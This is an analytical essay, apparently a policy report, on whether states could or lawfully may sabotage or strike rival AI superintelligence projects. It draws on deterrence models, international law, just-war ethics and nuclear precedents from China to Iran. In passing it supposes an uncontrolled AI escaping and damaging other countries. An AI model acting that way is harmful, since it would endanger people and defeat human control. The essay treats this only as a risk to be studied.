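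A state that expects to be attacked even if it shows restraint may have a reason to hurry. Mazarr argues that a country that reaches superintelligence in time could use it to prevent the attack. If he is right, a poor assurance against attack removes the reward for restraint and also makes a bid for dominance more valuable.

### A promise not to dominate

The leading state can offer an assurance of its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Rivals who believed this would have less reason to attack American AI projects.

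Such a promise faces two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become overwhelmingly powerful, when penalties that look severe today might seem trivial. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. American voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Even if a Chinese analyst trusted the current president, the next president might have different aims, and power might change either president's aims.

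Delaney suggests putting the promise into the AI itself. American models could have instructions never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build an AI that lacks the same instructions. This would address the change of presidents better than a speech would. However, the United States might be unwilling to bind itself so tightly, and a rival would need a way to check that the models had the instructions and followed them.

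The promise might not have to be fully convincing. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may be unsure whether AI can bring decisive superiority, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would use that superiority against them. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 70% chance, conditional on the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is 34%, well above the 20% threshold in the earlier example. If American reassurance reduced the last figure to 40%, the chance would fall to just under 20%, and the rival would hold off.

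It also helps if the rival has something to lose by attacking. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Mueller's strategies for averting attacks on AI projects include agreements to share technology, which make peace more attractive than an attack. But neither sharing nor a promise would ease the fear of an uncontrolled AI.

### Results from published models

Both inequalities have close counterparts in published work. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies cyberattacks that the victim can't reliably trace or may not notice. Its model has several potential attackers and one defender, who sees an imperfect signal and decides whom, if anyone, to retaliate against.

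They prove that a potential attacker strikes only when its benefit exceeds the rise in its own risk of retaliation. This is the rule G > (d − f)K with K, the penalty from retaliation, set to 1. The defender retaliates when its benefit from doing so exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent, with the penalty for hitting the wrong target also set to 1. In the earlier example, the equivalent benefit is 1 − C/(sL), or 0.8, and the probability of innocence after an alarm is about 0.7, so the defender strikes.

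The paper describes a real case in which the United States was willing to act but had misidentified the attacker. In 1998, while the country was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Defense Department discovered intrusions into its computer networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

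Baliga and colleagues find that better evidence always strengthens deterrence when it reduces false alarms, but can weaken it when a government pursues too much certainty. In the example with 135 alarms, suppose a new source identifies 20 of the 40 real bids with certainty. The other 115 alarms include only 20 bids, so each has a 17% chance of being real. This is below the 20% threshold, so the government stops acting on them.

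The government now never attacks an innocent project, but it attacks only 20 of the 50 bidders. The chance of a strike on a bidder has fallen from 80% to 40%, and the chance of a strike on a non-bidder has fallen from 10% to zero, so the difference between them has shrunk from 70 points to 40. More states would therefore find it worthwhile to bid. The weaker alarms would then be more likely to indicate real bids, and the government would probably return to acting on some of them.

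A government could avoid part of this problem by committing in advance to a rule for when to strike. Baliga and colleagues show that commitment improves deterrence, but the best rule doesn't always call for more retaliation and may call for less after especially ambiguous signals. Tougher threats may therefore not make up for poor intelligence.

Their model doesn't perfectly fit AI sabotage. Its defender responds to attacks that may already have happened, and much of the paper is about identifying which of several suspects is guilty. A government watching a large datacentre usually knows which country the datacentre is in, but has difficulty deciding whether the work inside amounts to a bid. The two inequalities still apply because they depend on the chance of punishing the innocent, whatever causes the mistake.

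Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model preventive war, which is closer to the decision a rival AI power would face. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. When a rival can see a state's decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. When it can't, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

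These results support both sides of the argument about MAIM. A threat of sabotage could keep the peace if states could follow one another's projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it could start a war if they couldn't, as their critics argue. However, Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case requires a rival to see the decision to militarise, which watching only buildings and chips wouldn't reveal.

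Uncertainty can make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* criticises earlier models for assuming that states know how the balance of power will shift. If states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, a rising power's inability to promise restraint can still cause war, but less often than those models predict. This fits the illustration reasonably well. Doubt about whether a project is a bid leads to mistaken strikes, but doubt about whether success would bring dominance reduces the expected loss and makes any strike less attractive.

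Analysts of the AI race disagree about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and work led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two possible motives for such a war: securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and denying them to rivals. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and suggests that shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. The result of such a game depends heavily on the payoffs the analyst assigns, and nobody has good evidence about how leaders would value the possible outcomes.

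### One analyst's odds

Delaney has tried to put probabilities on the whole chain of events, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state making the threat. The estimates are one person's judgement:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If China expects this, there is about a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
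- If both of these hold, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, but the result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 39% if every estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if every one were ten points lower.

The first estimate is about whether China recognises what is at stake, which is easier than recognising a particular project as a bid for dominance. Delaney counts the lack of a clear red line among the reasons why China might not act, so the second estimate reflects doubts about both whether China is willing to act and whether it would know when to. Even if China were certain to act effectively once it feared losing its power, the overall chance would rise only to 42%. Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out effective sabotage and the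 United States refuses to back down.

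## When would law and ethics permit a strike?

A government may have no right to strike a rival's AI project even if it judges that a strike is in its interest. The law matters even to a government that is willing to break it, because it affects whether allies will help and whether the victim may lawfully strike back.

### The ban on force and the exception for self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions, so it will never authorise an attack on an American or Chinese laboratory. That leaves Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

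The ban covers threats as well as attacks. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the stated circumstances would be. A government that tried to deter a rival by announcing it would bomb the rival's datacentres might therefore break the law even if it never carried out the threat.

Taken literally, Article 51 requires a state to wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. An older, looser standard sometimes lets a state strike first. In 1837 a British force crossed into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still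 use Webster's words to judge a state that strikes before it is attacked.

Lawyers disagree about whether this right to act early survived the UN Charter. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, describes a school that holds it did not, based on the plain words of Article 51. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), which draws on discussions among British lawyers and scholars at Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that most accept a right to avert an imminent attack. The difference between the two schools is smaller than it seems, because many in the stricter one hold that an attack has already begun once preparations are far advanced and the attacker has the intent and the means.

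The Bush administration claimed much more in its 2002 National Security Strategy, arguing that states should adapt the idea of an imminent threat to terrorists and hostile governments seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that the United States might have to act first even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. Wilmshurst writes that force against threats that have yet to take shape "has no basis in international law". One reason is that nobody can judge afterwards whether the strike was justified, because the threat never materialised, and a strike on an AI project would have the same problem.

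Daniel Bethlehem, who took part in the Chatham House discussions and later became the Foreign Office's chief lawyer, proposed a middle position in 2012. To decide whether an attack is imminent, he would consider how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether there is likely to be a later chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. Under his proposal, a state need not know exactly where the attack will happen if it has reasonable and objective grounds to expect one.

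Bethlehem wrote these principles for attacks by non-state groups, but others have extended them to governments' weapons programmes. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, uses them to argue that an Iranian nuclear attack on Israel was imminent because Iran would fire a warhead as soon as it had one. That argument relies heavily on Iran's threats and its record of armed activity, and an AI laboratory seldom has anything comparable.

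### What each rung would require

These rules apply only to force, which the lower rungs of the escalation ladder probably don't involve. International law has no general ban on spying. The fullest guide to how the law applies online is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Unlike the first edition, it covers far more than armed conflict (Jensen, 2018). The manual concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be, for instance if it damages the computers. A Lawfare article criticises the existing thresholds for requiring harmful effects or coercion, which leaves out a state's unauthorised access to AI training infrastructure. This gap benefits a government watching for a bid for dominance.

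Covert sabotage is harder to excuse. Corrupting a rival's training data may violate its sovereignty or the rule against coercive intervention. But it is unlikely to count as force, according to *Attacking Big Data*, a legal analysis of sabotage in the AI race from West Point's Lieber Institute. If so, the saboteur doesn't need to claim self-defence, and the arguments about imminence mostly don't apply.

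A strike short of force still needs a legal excuse, either as a countermeasure or on a plea of necessity. A countermeasure is a breach of one's own obligations, short of force, in response to a breach by the other side. Training a model breaches no obligation unless a treaty forbids it, so countermeasures are usually unavailable. Necessity requires no earlier wrong. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state can plead necessity if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Necessity fits the fear of an uncontrolled AI better than self-defence does, because nobody has to intend the harm. But a state that contributed to the peril can't use the plea, which is a problem for any government that is in the AI race itself.

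Under the "scale and effects" test adopted by the Tallinn experts, a destructive cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be one. Destroying a datacentre's chips by disabling their cooling would surely qualify. It is less clear whether erasing a model without harming the hardware would. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, describes the factors the experts would weigh. They include how severe and immediate the harm is, how directly it follows from the operation, how intrusive the operation is, and whether it has a military character.

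Some governments apply a broader test than physical damage. Norway says that digital sabotage with widespread economic effects may be a use of force. France says that a cyberattack causing significant economic damage could even be an armed attack. A frontier project contains billions of dollars' worth of hardware and may support much of a country's software industry, so under these views, wrecking it without a fire or an explosion could still count as a use of force or even an armed attack.

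The distinction between force and armed attack matters because a victim may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. The ICJ and most states regard only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, but the United States regards every use of force as one. Chinese officials planning to damage an American datacentre would therefore have to expect Washington to consider itself entitled to a military response, even if most other governments disagreed.

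Bombing a datacentre in another country is plainly a use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack. Without that country's consent or the Security Council's approval, it is lawful only as self-defence.

### Could training a model be an armed attack?

Training a model is not in itself an armed attack, because it involves no armed force. Wilmshurst does not count even a virus meant to paralyse another country's stock exchange as an armed attack. Preparing for war is not generally unlawful either. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that the only rules limiting a state's armaments are those it has accepted. If a government may build missiles, it may presumably train an AI that could help design them. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) criticises the law of force as short-sighted because it governs how wars begin and how states fight them but neglects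 the peacetime development of technologies such as AI. That may be a good reason to change the law, but the current law leaves the developer free to train the model.

A threatened state can make a stronger case by arguing that the training precedes an imminent attack. On Wilmshurst's account, imminence depends on more than time. A state may act when any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself, and it may consider how grave the attack would be. This resembles the reasoning behind MAIM, in which the last chance to stop a rival may come months before it attacks anyone.

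But there must still be an attack to stop, and the same principles require that the attacker intend it and be capable of it. Under them, possessing weapons of mass destruction without hostile intent doesn't give others a right to strike, though a government may consider how hard intent is to determine and how catastrophic a mistake would be. A laboratory halfway through an intelligence recursion doesn't yet have the weapon, and its government may not have thought about what to do with one.

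Suppose spies obtained an American order for a disarming strike on China, to begin as soon as an American AI found a way to locate every Chinese missile. The training run would then be a stage in a planned attack, and China could reasonably argue that the attack was imminent. Without such evidence, China would have to predict both what the AI would make possible and what an American president would decide to do with it.

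Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would perceive a rival's project as an imminent threat. They are probably right about how frightened those states would be, but a government can fear something that isn't legally imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues don't help their case by calling the response "preventive sabotage", since prevention is the one category of early force that most lawyers reject outright. The label does no harm on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, where the sabotage isn't force.

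The case for self-defence is even weaker against an uncontrolled AI, because its makers don't intend to attack anybody. The nearest comparison is a dangerous reactor or a careless virus laboratory across the border. The case would be stronger if the AI escaped and began damaging other countries. But lawyers already disagree about when a state may use force against armed groups on foreign soil, and an escaped AI would raise the same dispute.

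### Is a datacentre a lawful target?

A state with a right to use force must still choose a lawful target, and the law of armed conflict binds both sides however the fighting started. Lawyers had little occasion to apply that law to commercial datacentres until March 2026. That month, a day after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was soon damaged. The resulting outages affected banks. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial datacentres. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard asserted that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities.

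Legally, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is civilian. The law has no intermediate class for "dual-use" objects, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out, so a building that serves both soldiers and civilians can be a military objective.

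Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the test closely. The armed forces must be using the datacentre or be almost certain to use it in future. It is not enough that engineers once trained a military model there. A speculative advantage doesn't count, an attacker in doubt must presume that the object is civilian, and no one may bomb a datacentre to find out what it was for. (Iranian state media had given something like that as the reason for the strikes.)

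A commercial laboratory would not become a target merely by automating its research, because the weapons its AI might one day design are too speculative a military advantage. But it might already be a target if armed forces use its AI. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran, according to Just Security. Any datacentre that runs such systems for an army at war is a plausible target for that army's enemy, whether or not its owner is also pursuing superintelligence. The fear of superintelligence therefore adds little to the case for striking a datacentre in wartime, and in peacetime it doesn't give an attacker the right to use force in the first place.

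Even when a target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military and don't count damage to the civilian servers inside it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would. Under both approaches, a foreseeable loss of medical services that put patients at risk would count, but the inconvenience of a banking app that stops working would not. In the Red Cross's view, a state that could disable the relevant servers by cyberattack would have to do that instead of bombing the building.

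SMEX, a digital rights group, thinks datacentres should never be lawful targets. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility that an international agreement could treat AI datacentres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. That would remove much of the doubt about what inspectors or pilots were looking at, but it would also expose ordinary cloud computing to attack in wars unrelated to superintelligence.

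### Walzer's test of sufficient threat

A strike could be unlawful and still be right, particularly if the law doesn't cover a danger its drafters didn't foresee. The philosopher Michael Walzer offers the best-known moral test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He considers Webster's standard too strict, because a state may be in grave danger before the enemy is about to attack, but he also rejects preventive war. He draws the line at "sufficient threat", a term he admits is vague. It requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes this intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, greatly increases the risk.

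An AI project most easily meets the last of these. If a recursion is fast and its result is permanent, each month of delay makes resistance less likely to succeed. A threatened government still has to show that it faces this situation, which will be harder if Fearon is right about the durability of nuclear deterrence, or if progress comes in the thousand small steps that Mazarr expects.

Whether a project counts as active preparation for war depends on the stage it has reached. Buying chips is weak evidence, because chips have many uses. A government that secretly runs a recursion while working on missile defence and planning to use the results looks much more like it is preparing for war.

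Most AI projects don't show the intent that Walzer requires to justify a strike. He looks for current and particular signs of hostility, and a rival's ambition isn't enough. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can trust another with superintelligence. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a rival with no hostile plans. It explains why a government would be afraid, and Walzer introduced the intent requirement so that fear alone could not justify a war.

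The requirement seems less reasonable when the danger is loss of control. A laboratory that knowingly risks everyone's lives wrongs people even if it wishes them well. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a person can become liable to defensive force by choosing a risky activity, without intending any harm. His example is a careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian through no fault of the driver. AI developers seem to have less of an excuse than the driver, since experts have warned them repeatedly. But the pedestrian can see the car coming, while a foreign government would be acting on a disputed forecast. A missile strike would also endanger technicians and cleaners in the building who had no say in the research.

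### Necessity, last resort and proportionality

A strike is necessary only if it would avert the danger and nothing less harmful would. A threatened state usually has alternatives, such as negotiating or demanding inspections. It could also make its own nuclear forces harder to disarm, which would weaken the dominance threat at its source, or make its AI industry more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. These defensive measures would do much less against an uncontrolled AI, so it is easier to show that a strike is necessary in that case.

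The last-resort principle requires a state to use the time it has to try alternatives with a reasonable chance of working, but it doesn't have to try hopeless ones. A government that ignored a rival's project for two years and then announced that only bombing would work would be partly to blame for the emergency. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If he is right, a state should at least exhaust the measures it could reverse after a mistake.

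Proportionality, which compares the harm of a strike with the harm it prevents, may not limit strikes at all when the stakes are this large. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of five million lives. If an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill all eight billion people, the strike would, on average, save more lives than it took if it reduced that risk by more than a sixteenth of a percentage point. No intelligence service could detect a change that small, and a government could reach the same result for almost any large AI project, including its own. Proportionality can restrain a state only if the state must also show good evidence that the project is dangerous and that the strike would substantially reduce the danger.

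These tests are much easier to pass for less severe actions. A government might reasonably corrupt a rival's training run on evidence that would not justify killing anyone, provided it had good reason to think the sabotage wouldn't lead to escalation.

### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". It is unilateral because one state decides when to act, and coercive because it is meant to make another state give up something it wants. But all deterrence is coercive, including a threat to defend one's own border, so coerciveness doesn't by itself show that the threat is wrong.

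Hendrycks and Khoja counter that the bid for total dominance is itself an act of war, but this is hard to sustain as law. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression concerns the use of armed force, and research is not a use of armed force. The claim is more plausible as a moral one, because a government that tries to gain the power to destroy everyone else imposes a terrible risk on people who never agreed to it.

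Their defence is weaker where they describe sabotage as an effort to preserve "some balance of power", because Walzer specifically rejects wars for the balance of power, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Just and Unjust Wars*. A state's wish to become stronger doesn't justify attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that those wars were about relative position, whereas a strategic monopoly would threaten survival. This is a good answer, but as long as Fearon's doubts are reasonable, a government can't assume that a project would bring a strategic monopoly.

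MAIM's proponents also predict that norms will adapt to strategic realities, much as people came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but predicting that governments will accept sabotage doesn't show that they should. The comparison is also imperfect, because MAIM requires people to accept striking first. The United States tried to widen the right to strike first in 2002 and failed to persuade most other governments. In cyberspace, norms have recently moved partly in the other direction. France, Norway and Singapore now say that an operation without physical damage may count as force or an armed attack, which would make sabotaging a datacentre more serious.

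### If every state judges for itself

Somebody has to decide whether a project is a bid for dominance. Wilmshurst accepts that the threatened state first judges whether an attack is imminent, but requires it to judge in good faith, on grounds that others can assess, and to publish its evidence where possible. Evidence about an unreleased model would probably come from a spy inside the laboratory, so the state could hardly publish it.

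If the United States claims a right to strike China, China has the same right against the United States, and Russia has it against both. Lawfare reports that by January 2026, more than 50 countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI beyond foreign control. Few of these initiatives are close to a recursion, but if each state may judge the threat for itself, a nervous neighbour could decide otherwise. If one state then struck another, both would claim self-defence, because the victim would see the strike as an ordinary armed attack.

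A government running its own recursion is especially poorly placed to call a rival's recursion an act of war. To be consistent, it would have to offer to stop its own or to submit to the same inspections.

Scher and colleagues try to constrain these judgements in their draft agreement, which would let members take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, on credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The acting state would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, as soon as security allowed, and an executive council would review its actions. A member accused by another would have to provide clarification within five days. These safeguards are sensible, but Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement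 can stop a state from doing whatever it thinks its security requires.

The draft bases the right to act on Article 51 of the UN Charter and would apply it even against states that had never joined or had withdrawn, which is its weakest legal point. Members might consent in advance to force against themselves, but they can't consent for outsiders, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A more modest treaty could avoid this problem by banning unsupervised recursion without authorising military strikes. A member that broke the ban would commit a legal wrong, and the states it wronged could respond with countermeasures, possibly including covert sabotage short of force.

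## What happened when states set such lines for nuclear programmes?

Since the 1940s, governments trying to stop rivals from getting nuclear weapons have had to decide what would justify an attack and whether a rival had done it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* observes that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare. Nobody can know what would have happened without them. But the cases differ in how good the evidence was and how willing governments were to act, so they help to show how much each factor matters.

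### China, 1960–64

President Kennedy had a line in mind for China but never stated it clearly in public. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how Kennedy then mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, while his officials studied blockades, air strikes and sabotage by commandos from Taiwan.

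American intelligence on China's programme was poor. In documents that Burr and Richelson (2001) published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, the Air Force warned that China might test a bomb by late 1961, while the CIA suggested 1963. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from complete, but it produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964.

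In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in China's western desert. The CIA still predicted no test before the end of the year, because it believed China didn't have enough plutonium. On 15 October CIA scientists changed the forecast to some time in the next six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, and debris from the explosion showed that it was made of uranium rather than plutonium.

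A commando raid on Baotou alone would therefore have missed the plant that supplied the bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had warned in April 1964 that the United States might not know about all the targets. He estimated that an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan. Johnson had also studied how China would behave with a bomb and concluded that it would remain cautious.

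On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test happen rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. They remained open to a joint operation with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador wasn't interested. The approaching election may also have influenced the decision. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good, which seems right given that China did behave cautiously.

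Hendrycks and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that fear of a rising rival can make leaders consider preventive attacks. It is also evidence that leaders can change their minds once someone works out the consequences. The American analysts were wrong about the date, the material and the factory, but the State Department was right that the United States could live with the result. But China was trying to catch up with a country that had a huge nuclear arsenal. A state that expected a rival's AI to neutralise its deterrent would have less reason to be patient.

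### Osirak, 1981

Israel chose a more definite line for Iraq, the start-up of Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that Iraq was buying from France. Israel told the United Nations it had learned that the reactor would become operational, or "hot", in July or September 1981. Bombing it after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. The line therefore marked Israel's last acceptable opportunity to attack, which could have been years before Iraq had a bomb.

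Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) gives estimates of how much plutonium the Osiraq reactor could have made each year: about 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (Iraq), 4 (France) and 8 (Israel). Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so making enough for one could have taken from under eight months to five years. This would also have been hard to hide, because French technicians worked at the site, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly, and diverting enough material for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive rods about 1,200 times.

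Israel had better evidence of intent than anyone is likely to have about an AI laboratory. Saddam Hussein had said publicly in 1975 that buying the reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel also tried milder measures before it resorted to an air strike. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and damaged the reactor cores before France could ship them. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in Iraq in less than two minutes.

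All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor and noted that Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

Researchers still disagree about whether the raid worked. Reiter argues that it didn't significantly delay Iraq and may have spurred it on. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from prison, and the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while it built a secret programme elsewhere. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter discusses, points out that Iraq had to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it found very difficult, and that it still had no bomb in 1991.

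In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and takes a position between these accounts. She finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the attack, which led it to start one but also forced it onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her account seems the most convincing because it explains both the delay and the greater effort.

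In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state just starting out may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits the first case, since it is not known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel attacked in 2007. The leading AI laboratories look more like the advanced case. Their researchers would still know how to train the models after losing a datacentre, and their government would probably be more determined to protect the next one.

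### Iraq in 2003 and Syria in 2013

By 2002 the US government was plainly willing to attack Iraq, and the question was whether Iraq had the weapons. In October American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear judgement. In November the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and to declare everything it had, so if Iraq had no such weapons, it had to prove that it had none.

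Inspectors went back that month. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme after 218 inspections at 141 sites. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led survey group that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

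The evidence against Iraq included a shipment of aluminium tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts but Iraq wanted for artillery rockets. AI chips are far more ambiguous than those tubes. Saddam had also encouraged some doubt about his weapons in order to deter Iran. Inspectors had good access and the right answer, but they did not persuade American leaders. Inspections would likewise help settle arguments about AI only if the frightened government were prepared to believe them. Giving up its weapons did not protect Iraq from invasion.

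In Syria, by contrast, hardly anyone in Washington doubted what had happened. On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. Under that wording, a small attack could fall short of the line. In June 2013 the White House announced that Syrian government forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale and killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more help to the rebels.

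On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, and UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin. The attack crossed Obama's red line on any reasonable reading of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. But the British parliament voted against joining a strike, and Obama asked Congress to authorise one, which it seemed unlikely to do. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

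Obama's threat didn't prevent the attack, but it probably helped to remove most of Syria's chemical arsenal without a war, so its reputation as a failure is a little unfair. Syrian forces still used sarin again in April 2017, and three days later President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved. Although Obama's will to act was in doubt, a recognisable violation gave him something specific to bargain over. In Iraq, the United States was willing to act but had no active weapons programme to act against.

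### Iran, 2012–26

Iran is the best case for a numerical line. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. A state with a stock at 20% has already done most of the separating needed to reach weapons grade. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium contains 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235. In natural uranium, that amount is mixed with about 126 kilograms of other uranium isotopes, compared with 3.6 kilograms at 20% enrichment and 0.6 kilograms at 60%.

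This makes it possible to estimate breakout time, which for nuclear weapons means how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It is roughly the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do it. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges did slightly under one unit a year, so about 5,000 of them would need roughly a year. Making a working weapon would take longer. IAEA inspectors weighed the uranium, counted the centrifuges and reported every three months, so everyone could calculate breakout time from the same figures.

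On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20% for one weapon, which analysts put at about 240 to 250 kilograms in gas form. He expected Iran to reach that amount by mid-2013.

Iran kept enriching uranium but stayed below the line by converting much of the gas into oxide for reactor fuel, which takes time to convert back. By November 2013 it had produced about 410 kilograms at 20% but held only 196 kilograms as gas. The threat seems to have influenced Iran, though sanctions and negotiations were also under way. But the line didn't cover centrifuges, and Iran installed thousands more in the meantime, which shortened its breakout time.

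The 2015 nuclear deal addressed both problems. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, and limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and a year later Iran began breaking the limits one at a time. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that most observers blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching to 60%. It declared no production at 90%.

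By 2022 Iran's stock of 60% uranium was enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had passed Netanyahu's line on any sensible reading. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, by which time the stock had grown to an estimated 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The United States bombed the plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan on 22 June.

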